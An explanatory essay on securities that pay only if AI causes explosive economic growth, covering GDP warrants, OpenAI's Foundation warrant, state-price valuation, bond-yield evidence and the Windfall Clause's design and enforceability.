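# Securities that pay out only if AI causes explosive economic growth

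## What it means to give a claim now that pays only in one outcome

A contingent claim is a right to be paid only if a stated event happens. With fire insurance, for example, the policyholder owns the right from the day the policy starts, but it pays nothing unless the house burns. Companies and governments also issue contingent claims that pay out on good news, such as a share price that multiplies or a national economy that grows faster than forecast. These claims interest people concerned with how the world will divide the gains from artificial intelligence (AI), because the largest gains may never come, and if they do, they may go to very few owners.

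A company or government that might become immensely rich through AI can promise to share later, hand over ordinary shares now, or hand over a claim now that pays only if it does become that rich. The recent history of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, includes something close to each. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* describes the company's April 2026 call for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The proposal was not binding and left policymakers and AI companies to work out the design together.

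Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was in very preliminary talks about giving the US government 5% of the company in ordinary shares. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) based its estimate of the stake's value on the company's March valuation of $852 billion. Senator Bernie Sanders has a bill for a public fund that would hold shares in AI companies, and Ma (2026) quotes his reasoning that if the companies grow as fast as many analysts expect, the fund will grow with them. Shares also give their holder a financial interest in the company from the first day. Axios pointed out that a government holding OpenAI stock would have money at stake when it decided whether to limit the release of a model.

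The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds the contingent claim. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced that the Foundation held equity worth about $130 billion and would receive more if the company reached a valuation milestone. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the milestone as a share price that has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion gives a charity 5% of its shares, which costs the other owners $5 billion. If the company later shrinks to $40 billion, the charity's shares are worth $2 billion; if it grows to $2 trillion, they are worth $100 billion. Now suppose the company instead gives the charity a right to the same 5%, but only once the company is worth more than $1 trillion. The charity then has nothing if the company is worth $40 billion or even $900 billion, but still has $100 billion if it is worth $2 trillion.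 This second gift must be worth less today than the first, since it pays nothing in most of the outcomes in which the first one pays. It differs from a promise because the charity already owns the right. A later chief executive who regrets the gift cannot simply withdraw it, and the charity can go to court to enforce it.

### The instruments

The issuer of a security is the company or government that creates it and owes any payments on it. An option is the right, but not the duty, to buy or sell something at a price fixed in advance. For example, an option might let its holder buy one share for $150 at any time in the next five years. If the share climbs to $400, the holder can buy it for $150 and be $250 better off. If it never passes $150, the holder lets the option lapse. Two investors can write such an option between themselves without the knowledge of the company that issued the share.

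A warrant is a right, issued by a company or government itself, to receive shares or payments on stated conditions. Suppose a company with 100 shares worth $400 each, or $40,000 in all, has issued a warrant for ten new shares at $150 each. When the holder uses it, the holder pays in $1,500 and the company creates ten shares, so 110 shares now divide $41,500, or about $377 each. The holder gains about $227 a share instead of $250, and each existing share loses about $23. The company pays out no cash, but its existing owners bear the cost because they now own a smaller part of it.

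Many contingent claims also have a trigger, the measured event that makes the claim payable. The International Monetary Fund staff paper *State-Contingent Debt Instruments for Sovereigns* (2017) describes an unusually clear one in Grenada's 2015 debt deal. The government may postpone its payments by six months if a hurricane does more than $15 million of damage, and by twelve months if the damage exceeds $30 million. The damage figure comes from a regional insurance facility's model, so the finance ministry cannot choose it.

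A GDP-linked bond is a government bond whose interest or principal rises and falls with the country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year. The IMF staff describe two basic designs. In a "linker", the principal follows the level of GDP. On a $1,000 bond with 2% interest, a 10% rise in GDP increases the principal to $1,100 and the year's interest to $22. A 10% fall lowers them to $900 and $18. In a "floater", the principal stays at $1,000 and only the interest changes. If the terms set interest at 1% plus the growth rate, the holder gets $40 in a year of 3% growth and $10 in a year of no growth.

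A GDP warrant is a government security that pays only when the country's output passes stated levels or growth rates. Its payments are usually calculated as percentages of a notional, a face amount that the issuer never owes itself. Suppose a warrant with a notional of $1,000 pays 2% of the notional for every percentage point of growth above 5%. Without a cap, the holder gets nothing in a year of 3% growth, $60 in a year of 8% growth, and $500 in a year of 30% growth. With a cap of 10% of the notional, the holder gets $100 whether growth is 10%, 30% or 100%.

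### Money, output or shares

Once the payout is triggered, the issuer can owe a fixed sum of money, a share of output, or shares in a company. This choice largely determines what the claim is worth after very fast growth, though it seems to matter little in ordinary times. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical economy that starts with an output of $1 trillion a year and a company worth $500 billion. Each claim becomes payable if output passes $5 trillion within ten years. At 3% annual growth, output reaches only $1.34 trillion and none of the claims pays. At 30%, it reaches $13.8 trillion and all of them pay. All figures are in constant prices.

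| What the holder receives | Payment after ten years of 30% growth | Payment as a share of that year's output |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed $10 billion | $10 billion | 0.07% |
| 1% of the year's output | $138 billion | 1% |
| 1% of the company, if its value keeps pace with output | $69 billion | 0.5% |
| 1% of the company, if rivals cut its value to $50 billion | $0.5 billion | under 0.01% |

The fixed sum still buys what $10 billion bought before, which may be enough if the purpose is to protect people from poverty. But it is now such a small part of the economy that it does little to share the gains. A share of output keeps its proportion however large the economy becomes, but the issuer needs enough income to pay it. A government can raise that income through taxes, while a company that promised 1% of world output would have to earn that much first. A company can issue its own shares without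 needing any cash, but the holder takes the risk that a different company makes the gains.

Real contracts can combine a share of output with a fixed sum. According to the IMF's summary, Ukraine's 2015 GDP warrant pays 40% of real growth above 4%, with a yearly limit of 1% of GDP for the first five payment years and no limit afterwards. Argentina's warrant pays a share of output above a reference path until total payments reach 48% of the notional, so in an extreme boom the total payout is a fixed sum.

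A claim's payout condition can also be met without explosive economic growth. The milestone in the OpenAI Foundation's warrant is a tenfold rise in 15 years, which is equivalent to 16.6% a year. A successful company can achieve that while the world economy grows at 3%. The warrant is therefore a claim on one company's success, and it would pay in many futures where the economy as a whole grew at an ordinary rate.

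### What counts as explosive growth

World output has recently grown by about 3% a year. Explosive growth is many times faster, for example 30% a year. An economy doubles in about 23 years at 3%, in a little over seven at 10%, and in about two years and eight months at 30%. Over 15 years, it becomes 1.6 times as large at 3%, about four times at 10% and 51 times at 30%. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend thinking about how much larger the economy will become before naming a growth rate, because rates that look modest produce large changes. A country that is twice as rich in 15 years has grown by only 4.7% a year.

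Forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The high forecasts depend on AI removing a limit on growth. Machines have always needed people to work with them, so adding more machines eventually stops helping. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that this limit would disappear if AI and dexterous robots could replace almost all skilled labour, since an economy could then build its own workers. Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows this, but they doubt the conditions, which must all hold together: fast automation across the whole economy, continued spending on the things that get automated, buyers for the output and firms willing to invest, no destructive AI-driven cyber incidents,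 and technology that accelerates because AI automates research. Much of the argument depends on the second condition. If a product needs two tasks in fixed proportion, and AI makes one a thousand times faster while the other only doubles in speed, output only doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) repeats this point from earlier growth theory, that rapid progress in some tasks cannot sustain aggregate growth while essential slow ones remain. For the next 10 to 15 years, Moll and Imas consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline than 10%, and they have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

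Faster progress in AI does not settle whether explosive growth is coming, because experts disagree mainly about what advanced AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. In the expert survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median forecast for annual US growth was 2.5%, rising only to around 4% if AI comes to surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Some of the economists cited the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robotic factories, according to the survey's summary for general readers. These low forecasts deserve somewhat less weight because the researchers suspect that participants leaned too heavily on the historical data shown in the survey, as InvestmentNews reports in *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. The scenario may also have stopped short of the full autonomy that the 30% models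 assume. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found a boom in data-centre investment and only small effects on aggregate productivity, which is what we would expect to see so far whether or not explosive growth is coming.

### Cheap to give, fragile to enforce

This uncertainty makes a contingent claim attractive. Such a claim is said to be cheap to give, because the issuer pays only in a future in which it can afford to, and gives up little today if that future is unlikely. The IMF staff add a political reason, which is that governments find it easier to promise payments that fall due in good times than payments that fall due in bad ones. In debt negotiations, a claim of this sort can also help the two sides agree, since a pessimistic debtor thinks it nearly worthless and an optimistic creditor accepts it as valuable. With AI the positions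 may be reversed. Moll and Imas note that forecasts of double-digit growth are common among AI insiders, and a company that believes its own forecasts should not regard a claim on explosive growth as nearly worthless. A claim can also seem cheaper than it is when it is issued. The IMF staff observed that governments in a debt crisis care most about the payments immediately ahead, and that some of them conceded generous terms for the good outcome as a result.

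The other assertion is that contingent claims are hard to enforce. Payment comes due years after signing, often under different leaders, and the issuer owes the most when it has the most to gain by not paying. In an early example, Mexico sold bonds between 1977 and 1980 whose principal was tied to the dollar price of its oil exports. Oil rose and the formula worked, but the government converted the payout at an official exchange rate, a term that had seemed secondary. That rate was worse for investors, and according to the IMF, they ended with a net loss.

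The Brady deals, in which indebted countries exchanged bank loans for tradable bonds between 1989 and 1997, had more mixed results. Some of these bonds carried rights to extra payments if oil prices, the terms of trade or GDP improved. It was unclear which index Bulgaria's contract meant, and how to treat revised statistics under Bosnia's. Many of the rights, including Bosnia's, still paid significant sums. Mexico and Bulgaria bought theirs back once payments were clearly coming. Some contracts allow this through a call right, which lets the issuer buy a security back at a price set by its terms. Using it breaks no promise, but it can take the claim away from its holder just as the good outcome arrives.

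## What it costs to give a claim on explosive growth

A claim that pays $100 only after explosive growth is worth much less than $100 today. The growth may never come, and if it does, people will be much richer, so an extra $100 will matter less to them. Both effects are included in the state price, which is today's value of one dollar paid only in a given future outcome.

### State prices

To find a state price, start with the probability of the outcome. Multiply it by a time discount, since people prefer a dollar now to a dollar later. Then multiply by how much an extra dollar will matter in that outcome compared with today. Economists call the benefit of one extra dollar its marginal utility, so the formula is:

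state price = probability × time discount × (marginal utility then ÷ marginal utility now)

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) gives the general rule that the price of any asset is the average, over all possible outcomes, of its payoff times a "stochastic discount factor", which takes the place of the last two terms above.

Economists often assume that marginal utility is proportional to c^−γ, where c is consumption and γ (gamma) measures risk aversion. With γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), a person who consumes ten times as much gets a tenth of the benefit from an extra dollar. With γ = 2, the benefit falls to a hundredth.

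Suppose there is a 10% chance that everyone's consumption will be ten times higher. A right to $100 in that outcome costs 10% × 1/10 × $100, or $1, with logarithmic utility and before time discounting. With a risk aversion of 2, it costs 10% × 1/100 × $100, or $0.10. Discounting at 2% a year for 15 years would reduce both figures by about a quarter.

A right to 1% of that year's output costs more, because the payment grows with the economy. If output rises tenfold, 1% of it equals 10% of today's output. Multiplying by the state prices of 0.01 and 0.001 gives a cost of 0.1% of today's output with logarithmic utility and 0.01% with a risk aversion of 2. In an economy of $1 trillion, that is $1 billion and $100 million. With logarithmic utility, the size of the boom doesn't affect the cost. If output rose a hundredfold instead of tenfold, the payment would be ten times larger, but each dollar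 would matter a tenth as much. With higher risk aversion, a share of output is cheaper to give when the boom is bigger.

These answers depend heavily on risk aversion, γ, which nobody has measured for people ten times richer than today. In this example, raising γ by 1 divides the cost by ten, and recent papers on AI and asset prices use values from 2 to 4. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction, also found its results extremely sensitive to γ.

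### Evidence from interest rates

An ordinary government bond pays in every outcome, so its price is the sum of all the state prices for its payment date. That price can therefore be used to check whether investors expect explosive growth. In the example above, suppose consumption stays the same in the other 90% of outcomes. With logarithmic utility and no time discounting, a bond that pays $100 costs $91, of which $90 is for the ordinary outcomes and $1 is for the boom. If nobody expected a boom, it would cost $100. The lower price means a higher interest rate, by about 0.6 percentage points a year over 15 years.

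In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) proposed using real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. They point out that fear of extinction would also raise rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. In the example, a 10% chance of extinction lowers the bond's price to $90 and raises the rate by 0.7 percentage points, so it is impossible to tell from a high rate alone whether investors expect a boom or a catastrophe. Their evidence that growth expectations affect real rates comes from inflation-linked bonds in four countries and inflation forecasts for 89.

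In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues argued that because 30- to 50-year real rates were low, either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or markets were badly underestimating it. But low rates are stronger evidence against a high probability of transformative AI than against a modest one. A 50% chance of the tenfold boom would add about four percentage points to the 15-year rate, which would be hard to miss. Other influences on interest rates could easily mask the 0.6 points added by a 10% chance.

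Some critics doubted that marginal utility would fall so far. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth gives people ten times as much of today's goods, they may have little use for more money, but they may want it badly if it can buy an extra century of healthy life. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* also raised the possibility of longer lives, and another replied that new goods have historically slowed the fall in marginal utility without reversing it. That seems the safer assumption, but if it is wrong, claims on explosive growth cost more to give than the examples suggest.

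Real rates have risen since. In March 2026, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) still discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not showing up in interest rates. By August, the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was around 3%, close to an 18-year high. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported this figure and cited investors who mainly blamed heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) reported JPMorgan Private Bank's more optimistic reading that investors may be expecting a productivity boom.

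Strategists at the bank ING tried to separate these causes. They attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and about 70% of that fifth to expected productivity growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). By that estimate, expected productivity growth explains about a seventh of the rise. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) adds that lower investment in housing has so far offset the upward pressure from data centres. Because yields have so many causes, their level is weak evidence of the price of a claim on explosive growth.

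Andrews and Farboodi ran a narrower test, measuring US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks, whereas they should have risen if good news about AI makes investors expect faster growth. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases after which the median forecast for general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved earlier. The pattern held when any one release was excluded, but excluding certain pairs or trios made it statistically insignificant.

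In the simplest model, these falls imply that each release either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or cut the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. Andrews and Farboodi consider these effects surprisingly large and look at other explanations. One is that AI gains go to wealthy people, who save most of them and so bid up bond prices.

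Another explanation is that faster growth makes government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, because tax revenue grows with the economy and most spending does not. But if investors thought the debt had become safer, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen around the releases, and Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that price.

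The explanation that matters most for contingent claims is that buyers of safe bonds may not expect to share in the boom. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by Daniel Björkegren, may support this explanation. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. One possible reason is that investors expect the gains from open models to spread more widely.

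### Who gains from holding a claim

A state price based on average consumption assumes that everybody gets richer together. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, considers a household that loses out. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, specified the model, and AI agents wrote most of the paper. In the model's most extreme case, a sudden advance in AI raises output tenfold but cuts the household's share of consumption to a twentieth of what it was, so the household consumes half as much as before.

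The table applies this case to the earlier right to $100, which has a 10% chance of paying. All values are before time discounting.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Value to someone who becomes ten times richer | Value to someone whose consumption halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $20 |
| 2 | $0.10 | $40 |
| 3 | $0.01 | $80 |
| 4 | $0.001 | $160 |

With a risk aversion of 2, the same right is worth 400 times as much to the household that loses its income as to the person who gets rich. In the last row, the household would pay $160 for a one-in-ten chance of $100, because at that level of risk aversion, an extra dollar is worth 16 times as much to a household that has lost half its consumption as it was before the loss. The figure holds only for small amounts, because each dollar received makes the next one worth less.

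This difference is the best argument for contingent claims, much stronger than the low probability of the trigger. If an AI company's owners give the claim to others who would also own much of the booming economy, they accomplish little beyond moving money between rich people. If they give it to people who live on wages, those people get insurance against losing that income. The insurance is incomplete because AI could also destroy someone's wages without the trigger ever being met.

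People can already get some protection by buying shares in listed AI companies, and Chen argues that this demand raises the share prices. In a milder case, output rises by 50% and the household's consumption falls by 25%. If investors see a 1% chance of this each year, AI shares trade at about 26 times their dividends and other shares at about 13. A one-in-five chance that the advance causes extinction reduces those figures to about 20 and 12, since no investment pays off after extinction. Real AI shares are also expensive for other reasons, including optimism about profits, so their prices do not confirm the theory. Chow and colleagues note that it is unclear whether faster expected growth should raise or lower share prices, because the higher interest rates it brings make future profits worth less today.

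Listed shares are also an imperfect hedge, because founders and early investors hold much of the equity in AI, and some of the companies that will profit most may not exist yet. A claim on a private AI company's shares would therefore give wage earners protection they cannot buy on a stock exchange. Government transfers could also protect them. In Chen's tenfold case, a 30% tax on the AI owners leaves the household with 3.5 times its original consumption, even if 27% of the money raised is wasted.

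Giving such protection might also benefit the giver. In another of Chen's examples, a very cautious household would permanently give up 1% of its consumption to stop AI development, even though a good outcome is more than twice as likely as a bad one. If it could insure against the bad outcome, it would let development continue. Chen's preface warns that the general proposition behind this example is wrong as written and holds only without extinction risk. It is still plausible that people who own a share of the gains from AI have less reason to oppose its development.

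### Claims settled in shares

The payments discussed so far are money or a part of output. The cost is calculated differently when a company gives away its own shares, because today's share price already includes the value of the futures in which the company becomes enormous. A right to receive a share only in those futures is worth the part of today's price that comes from them. That part can be large if the company's investors are mostly hoping for a huge success.

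Suppose a company gives a charity the right to receive one share, free, in year 15 if the share price is then above ten times today's. The interest rate is 4%, and the company pays no dividends and issues no other shares. The share's volatility, a measure of how widely its returns vary from year to year, is 50%. The standard option formula, which Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973, requires two intermediate numbers:

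d₂ = [ln(1/10) + (r − σ²/2) × T] ÷ (σ√T)

d₁ = d₂ + σ√T

Here r is the interest rate, σ the volatility and T the number of years. The top of the fraction is −2.30 − 1.28 = −3.58 and the bottom is 1.94, so d₂ is −1.85 and d₁ is 0.09. The probability of meeting the trigger is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below d₂, which is about 3%. The value of the right, measured in shares, is the chance that the draw falls below d₁, which is about 0.54. The table compares these results with those for a lower volatility and for a fixed payment of $100 on the same trigger.

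| Volatility | Probability of meeting the trigger | Average share price if it is met | Value of a right to one share | Value of a right to $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 17 times today's | 0.19 of a share | $1.12 |
| 50% | 3% | 30 times today's | 0.54 of a share | $1.77 |

A fixed $100 payment with an unlikely trigger is cheap to promise because the payment stays the same however far the share price rises. But a share that has passed the trigger is worth at least ten times today's price, and thirty times on average at 50% volatility. A 3% chance of thirty times today's price, discounted over 15 years, is worth about half of today's price. A company that gives away conditional rights to shares worth $100 today therefore gives up about $54, which makes it less surprising that rights to OpenAI shares could be valued at $26.8 billion.

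The 3% is a "risk-neutral" probability, not a forecast. The formula adjusts the probabilities as if every asset grew on average at the safe interest rate, so it can price risk without an estimate of how much investors dislike it. If investors actually expect the share to return 10% a year, the same volatility implies about an 8% chance of passing the trigger.

The formula is much less reliable over 15 years than over three months. It assumes traders can continuously offset their risk by buying and selling the share, which they cannot do with a private company. It also requires a guess at a single volatility for the whole period, and the table shows how much the value depends on that guess. Companies often become steadier as they grow, so using a young company's volatility for all 15 years tends to overstate the value.

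Most of the value also comes from outcomes that are hard to believe. At 50% volatility, the formula gives the share a 0.8% chance of rising more than thirtyfold, and those outcomes account for 0.32 of the 0.54. A company worth $1 trillion today would have to be worth more than $30 trillion, roughly a year of current US output. That seems close to impossible without explosive growth, so the formula probably overstates the cost for a company that is already very large. Explosive growth would make it possible, but interest rates would then probably not stay at 4%.

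AI progress may also come in jumps, while the formula assumes that prices move smoothly. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from technology companies' investment plans that one AI boom multiplies the AI sector's productivity by about 2.7. They then assume a 50% chance of another boom in each of two years, which gives a 25% chance of no further booms, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. These outcomes add between 5 and 58 percentage points to GDP by 2030. If two further booms would trigger the payout but one would not, the claim's value depends almost entirely on the probability of the second, and a smooth formula could price the claim too high or too low.

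### How givers judge the cost

The person who gives a claim may see its cost very differently from an investor. A founder might think a tenfold boom has a 50% chance when outsiders think 10%. If the founder wants money in order to consume and has logarithmic utility, a right to $100 in the boom costs the founder $5, compared with $1 at the outsiders' odds. That is still cheap, because the founder expects to be rich if the boom happens. But a founder who mainly wants control of the company, or a larger fortune than a rival's, may value a dollar just as much after the boom, in which case the right costs $50. Optimistic founders may therefore be especially reluctant to give away a percentage of the company, even if they would happily promise a fixed sum.

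Someone who does not believe the trigger will be met may give away a large percentage as if it cost nothing. This is a mistake if investors would pay for the claim, because the giver could have sold it instead. But market prices are an imperfect guide to what the claim is worth. Investors at first paid very little for Argentina's GDP warrants, which later produced large payments. A negotiator who expects never to pay also has little reason to insist on a cap or to settle what happens if the trigger is met by accident.

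Accounting can delay when shareholders and voters learn about the cost of a claim, though it does not change what the claim is worth. Under US rules, a company that classifies a warrant as equity generally records it at its value on the day of issue and does not revise the figure as the share price rises. If the company classifies the warrant as a liability, it must revalue it every quarter and report losses as the share price rises. A government that budgets in cash records nothing until a payment falls due.

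By then a successor government may have to pay, and it will face other demands for the same windfall. Kung, Lustig and Paron point to the US budget surpluses of the late 1990s, which tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up within a couple of years. They argue that voters press hard for tax cuts when growth brings in extra revenue, but hardly ever for tax rises when growth disappoints. A government that has promised warrant holders part of the revenue from a boom will therefore have to pay them just when voters expect that money for themselves.

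## The Windfall Clause and other proposals tied to transformative AI

The best-known proposal for a contingent claim on AI wealth is *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), which suggests that AI companies sign a binding contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever reach a size that no company has achieved before. The money would go to a "distributor", a charity or trust that spends it for the benefit of humanity. The researchers worked at the University of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and OpenAI was one of their funders.

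### What a company would owe

The trigger is a company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the combined output of all countries. As with income tax brackets, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues offered these rates as an illustration and expected later versions to differ.

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
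|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit. A company whose profit equalled 5% of world output would owe about 16% of its profit.

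In 2018, Apple's profit was about 0.06% of world output. Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, was the only existing company in the second bracket, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the third. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, says even the most profitable company is several hundred billion dollars short of the 1% mark. The small payments in the second bracket have a legal purpose, because a company that has already made them for several years will find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

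The profit figure would come from the company's accounts and the world output figure from a body such as the World Bank, though output may be hard to estimate in a fast-changing economy. Because the brackets grow with world output, inflation and ordinary growth do not push companies into them. But this also means that the trigger depends on how concentrated profits are, and explosive growth alone need not set it off. If ten AI companies each earn 0.9% of world output, together they owe 0.08% of world output. If one company earns the same total, it owes 1.6%, twenty times as much. The Clause would therefore raise very little from a boom in which several companies compete, even if their shareholders became extremely rich.

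### Why a company might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing the Windfall Clause costs a company little. They imagined a company in 2019 with a 1% chance, which they considered optimistic, of earning $5 trillion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounting at 10% a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Their formula multiplies payments by 0.9 for each year of delay, which is a discount rate of 11%. A 10% rate gives an expected cost of about $1.1 billion.

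That difference matters much less than the choice of date and probability. If the same payments had a 5% chance of starting in 2040, their expected cost in 2026 would be about $71 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues expected companies to become less willing to sign as the windfall came closer, so they called the project time-sensitive.

In return, and long before it had to pay, the company would get goodwill from customers, easier recruitment and some protection from hostile governments. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. This finding probably doesn't apply well to AI companies, where much of the pay comes in shares that the Clause would make less valuable. The political argument seems stronger. If a company earned 2% of world output while millions of people lost their jobs,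 governments would be tempted to tax it heavily or seize its assets, so the Clause might partly replace payments the company would have to make anyway.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found another possible reason to sign in a mathematical model of companies racing to build transformative AI. Each company chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if that company wins. Safety slows a company down, so the winner is the one with the highest capability minus safety. If every company knows how capable the others are, the winner's choice depends on its lead in capability over the runner-up and on "enmity", which is how bad a company considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster:

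winner's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the winner's safety is 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. The Clause makes losing less painful because part of the winner's profit goes to causes the losers also value. This multiplies enmity by (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τd), where τ is the share of profit pledged and d is how much the companies dislike the donations, on the same scale as enmity. If d is 0.2, pledging half the profit raises safety to 0.45, and pledging 80% raises it to 1. A pledge of 10%, about what the illustrative brackets require from a $5 trillion profit, raises it only to 0.27. To make the race much safer, the Clause would have to require a far larger pledge than the published example does.

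Companies in this model gain from joining under a wide range of conditions, especially when the race is dangerous, and they rarely want to leave after learning who is ahead. A company might still hope to benefit from a safer race without pledging anything, so Bova and colleagues suggest a version that takes effect only if all competitors sign. They assume that the winner will pay what it pledged.

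No AI company is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause. The closest example is OpenAI's former cap on its investors' profits, which O'Keefe and colleagues mention as a similar model. One obstacle is that investors may prefer a competitor that hasn't signed one. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the company could owe the charity shares instead of cash, and then sell new investors preferred shares with a better claim on the windfall. This would help the company raise money, but at the charity's expense.

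### Whether the promise would hold

A shareholder might object that the directors had no right to promise away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Delaware courts generally defer to directors' business decisions but require corporate gifts to be reasonable. As a guide, they use the federal limit on tax-deductible gifts, which is 10% of taxable income. Under the illustrative brackets, a company would give away more than 10% of its profit once that profit exceeded about 1.9% of world output.

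O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the promise to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, a year when investors had valued the company at only $100 million. The options eventually brought Zuckerberg more than $5.3 billion before tax, but that did not make them excessive pay when the company granted them. This argument gets weaker as the windfall gets more likely. Directors who tell investors to expect enormous profits from AI will find it hard to tell a judge that the expected cost of the Clause is small.

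A shareholder also has only about three years from the signing to challenge the Clause, since Delaware courts do not treat each later payment under a contract as a new wrong. Even if a challenge succeeded, a court would probably not block the payments, because that would deprive an innocent charity of its contractual rights. The charity's rights are clearest if it gives something in return, such as publicising the company's gifts. US courts often enforce promises to charities without such an exchange, but courts in New York and California require the charity, or someone else, to have acted on the promise.

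If the company refused to pay, the distributor would have to sue. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a forum post by a law student, argues that the distributor might win very little under English law. English courts award damages for a lost chance of profit unless they consider it "remote speculation", and a judge might see the prospect of a company earning 1% of world output that way until the year it happened. A court could instead order the company to keep its promise, but it usually will not if money would be adequate compensation. It also refuses if the distributor gave nothing in return, or if the order would force the company to break a contract with an innocent third party.

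A company may therefore find it cheaper to break the contract. If it owes $100 billion and sees a 30% chance that a court will award the full sum, it saves $70 billion on average by not paying, before legal fees and damage to its reputation. But this problem mostly arises before the windfall. Once the company has reported its profits, the charity can calculate what it is owed, and the judge doesn't need to forecast them.

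The more serious danger is that the company moves its technology out of the contract's reach before the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues considered simpler ways to do this and noted three safeguards. The contract can cover subsidiaries, the law forbids dividends that leave a company unable to meet its debts, and the proceeds from selling the technology would count as profit. The law student describes a way around the last of these. A majority shareholder who privately expects a windfall could make the company exchange its AI division for shares in a second company that never signed the contract, and have those shares given directly to the first company's shareholders. To undo the deal, the charity would have to prove what the division was worth at the time and that both companies had acted in bad faith.

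The post recommends a clause that promises a special class of shares, because English courts regard some shares as unique and are more willing to order a company to deliver them. The clause would help if the company openly refused to pay, but it would not by itself help after a transfer like this one, since the charity would receive shares in a company that had already given away its most valuable division.

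A company with profits of several percent of world output could also lobby legislators, bribe officials or use its own AI to win in court. To make the contest fairer, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company should pay the charity's legal fees and give it access to the same AI. They admit this would not be enough if the rule of law broke down.

Others would prefer to tax the windfall, because taxes have more democratic legitimacy and a state has more power than a charity to collect money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept both points and would let a well-designed global tax replace the Clause. They argue that a single company can adopt the Clause without waiting for a political majority, and that the Clause can pay people everywhere, whereas a national tax mostly benefits the country where the company is based.

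### Insurance that pays if robots take most jobs

In *Robots took most jobs insurance*, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposes a financial claim that requires no promise from an AI company. His suggested trigger is a fall in the labour force participation rate (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years and before a stated date.

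The insurance starts with assets that should keep much of their value whether or not AI causes explosive growth, such as global index funds of shares, bonds and property. A seller splits each unit of the fund into two rights. One delivers the unit if the trigger is met by the deadline, and the other delivers it if the deadline passes first. Exactly one will pay, so together they must always cost the same as the unit.

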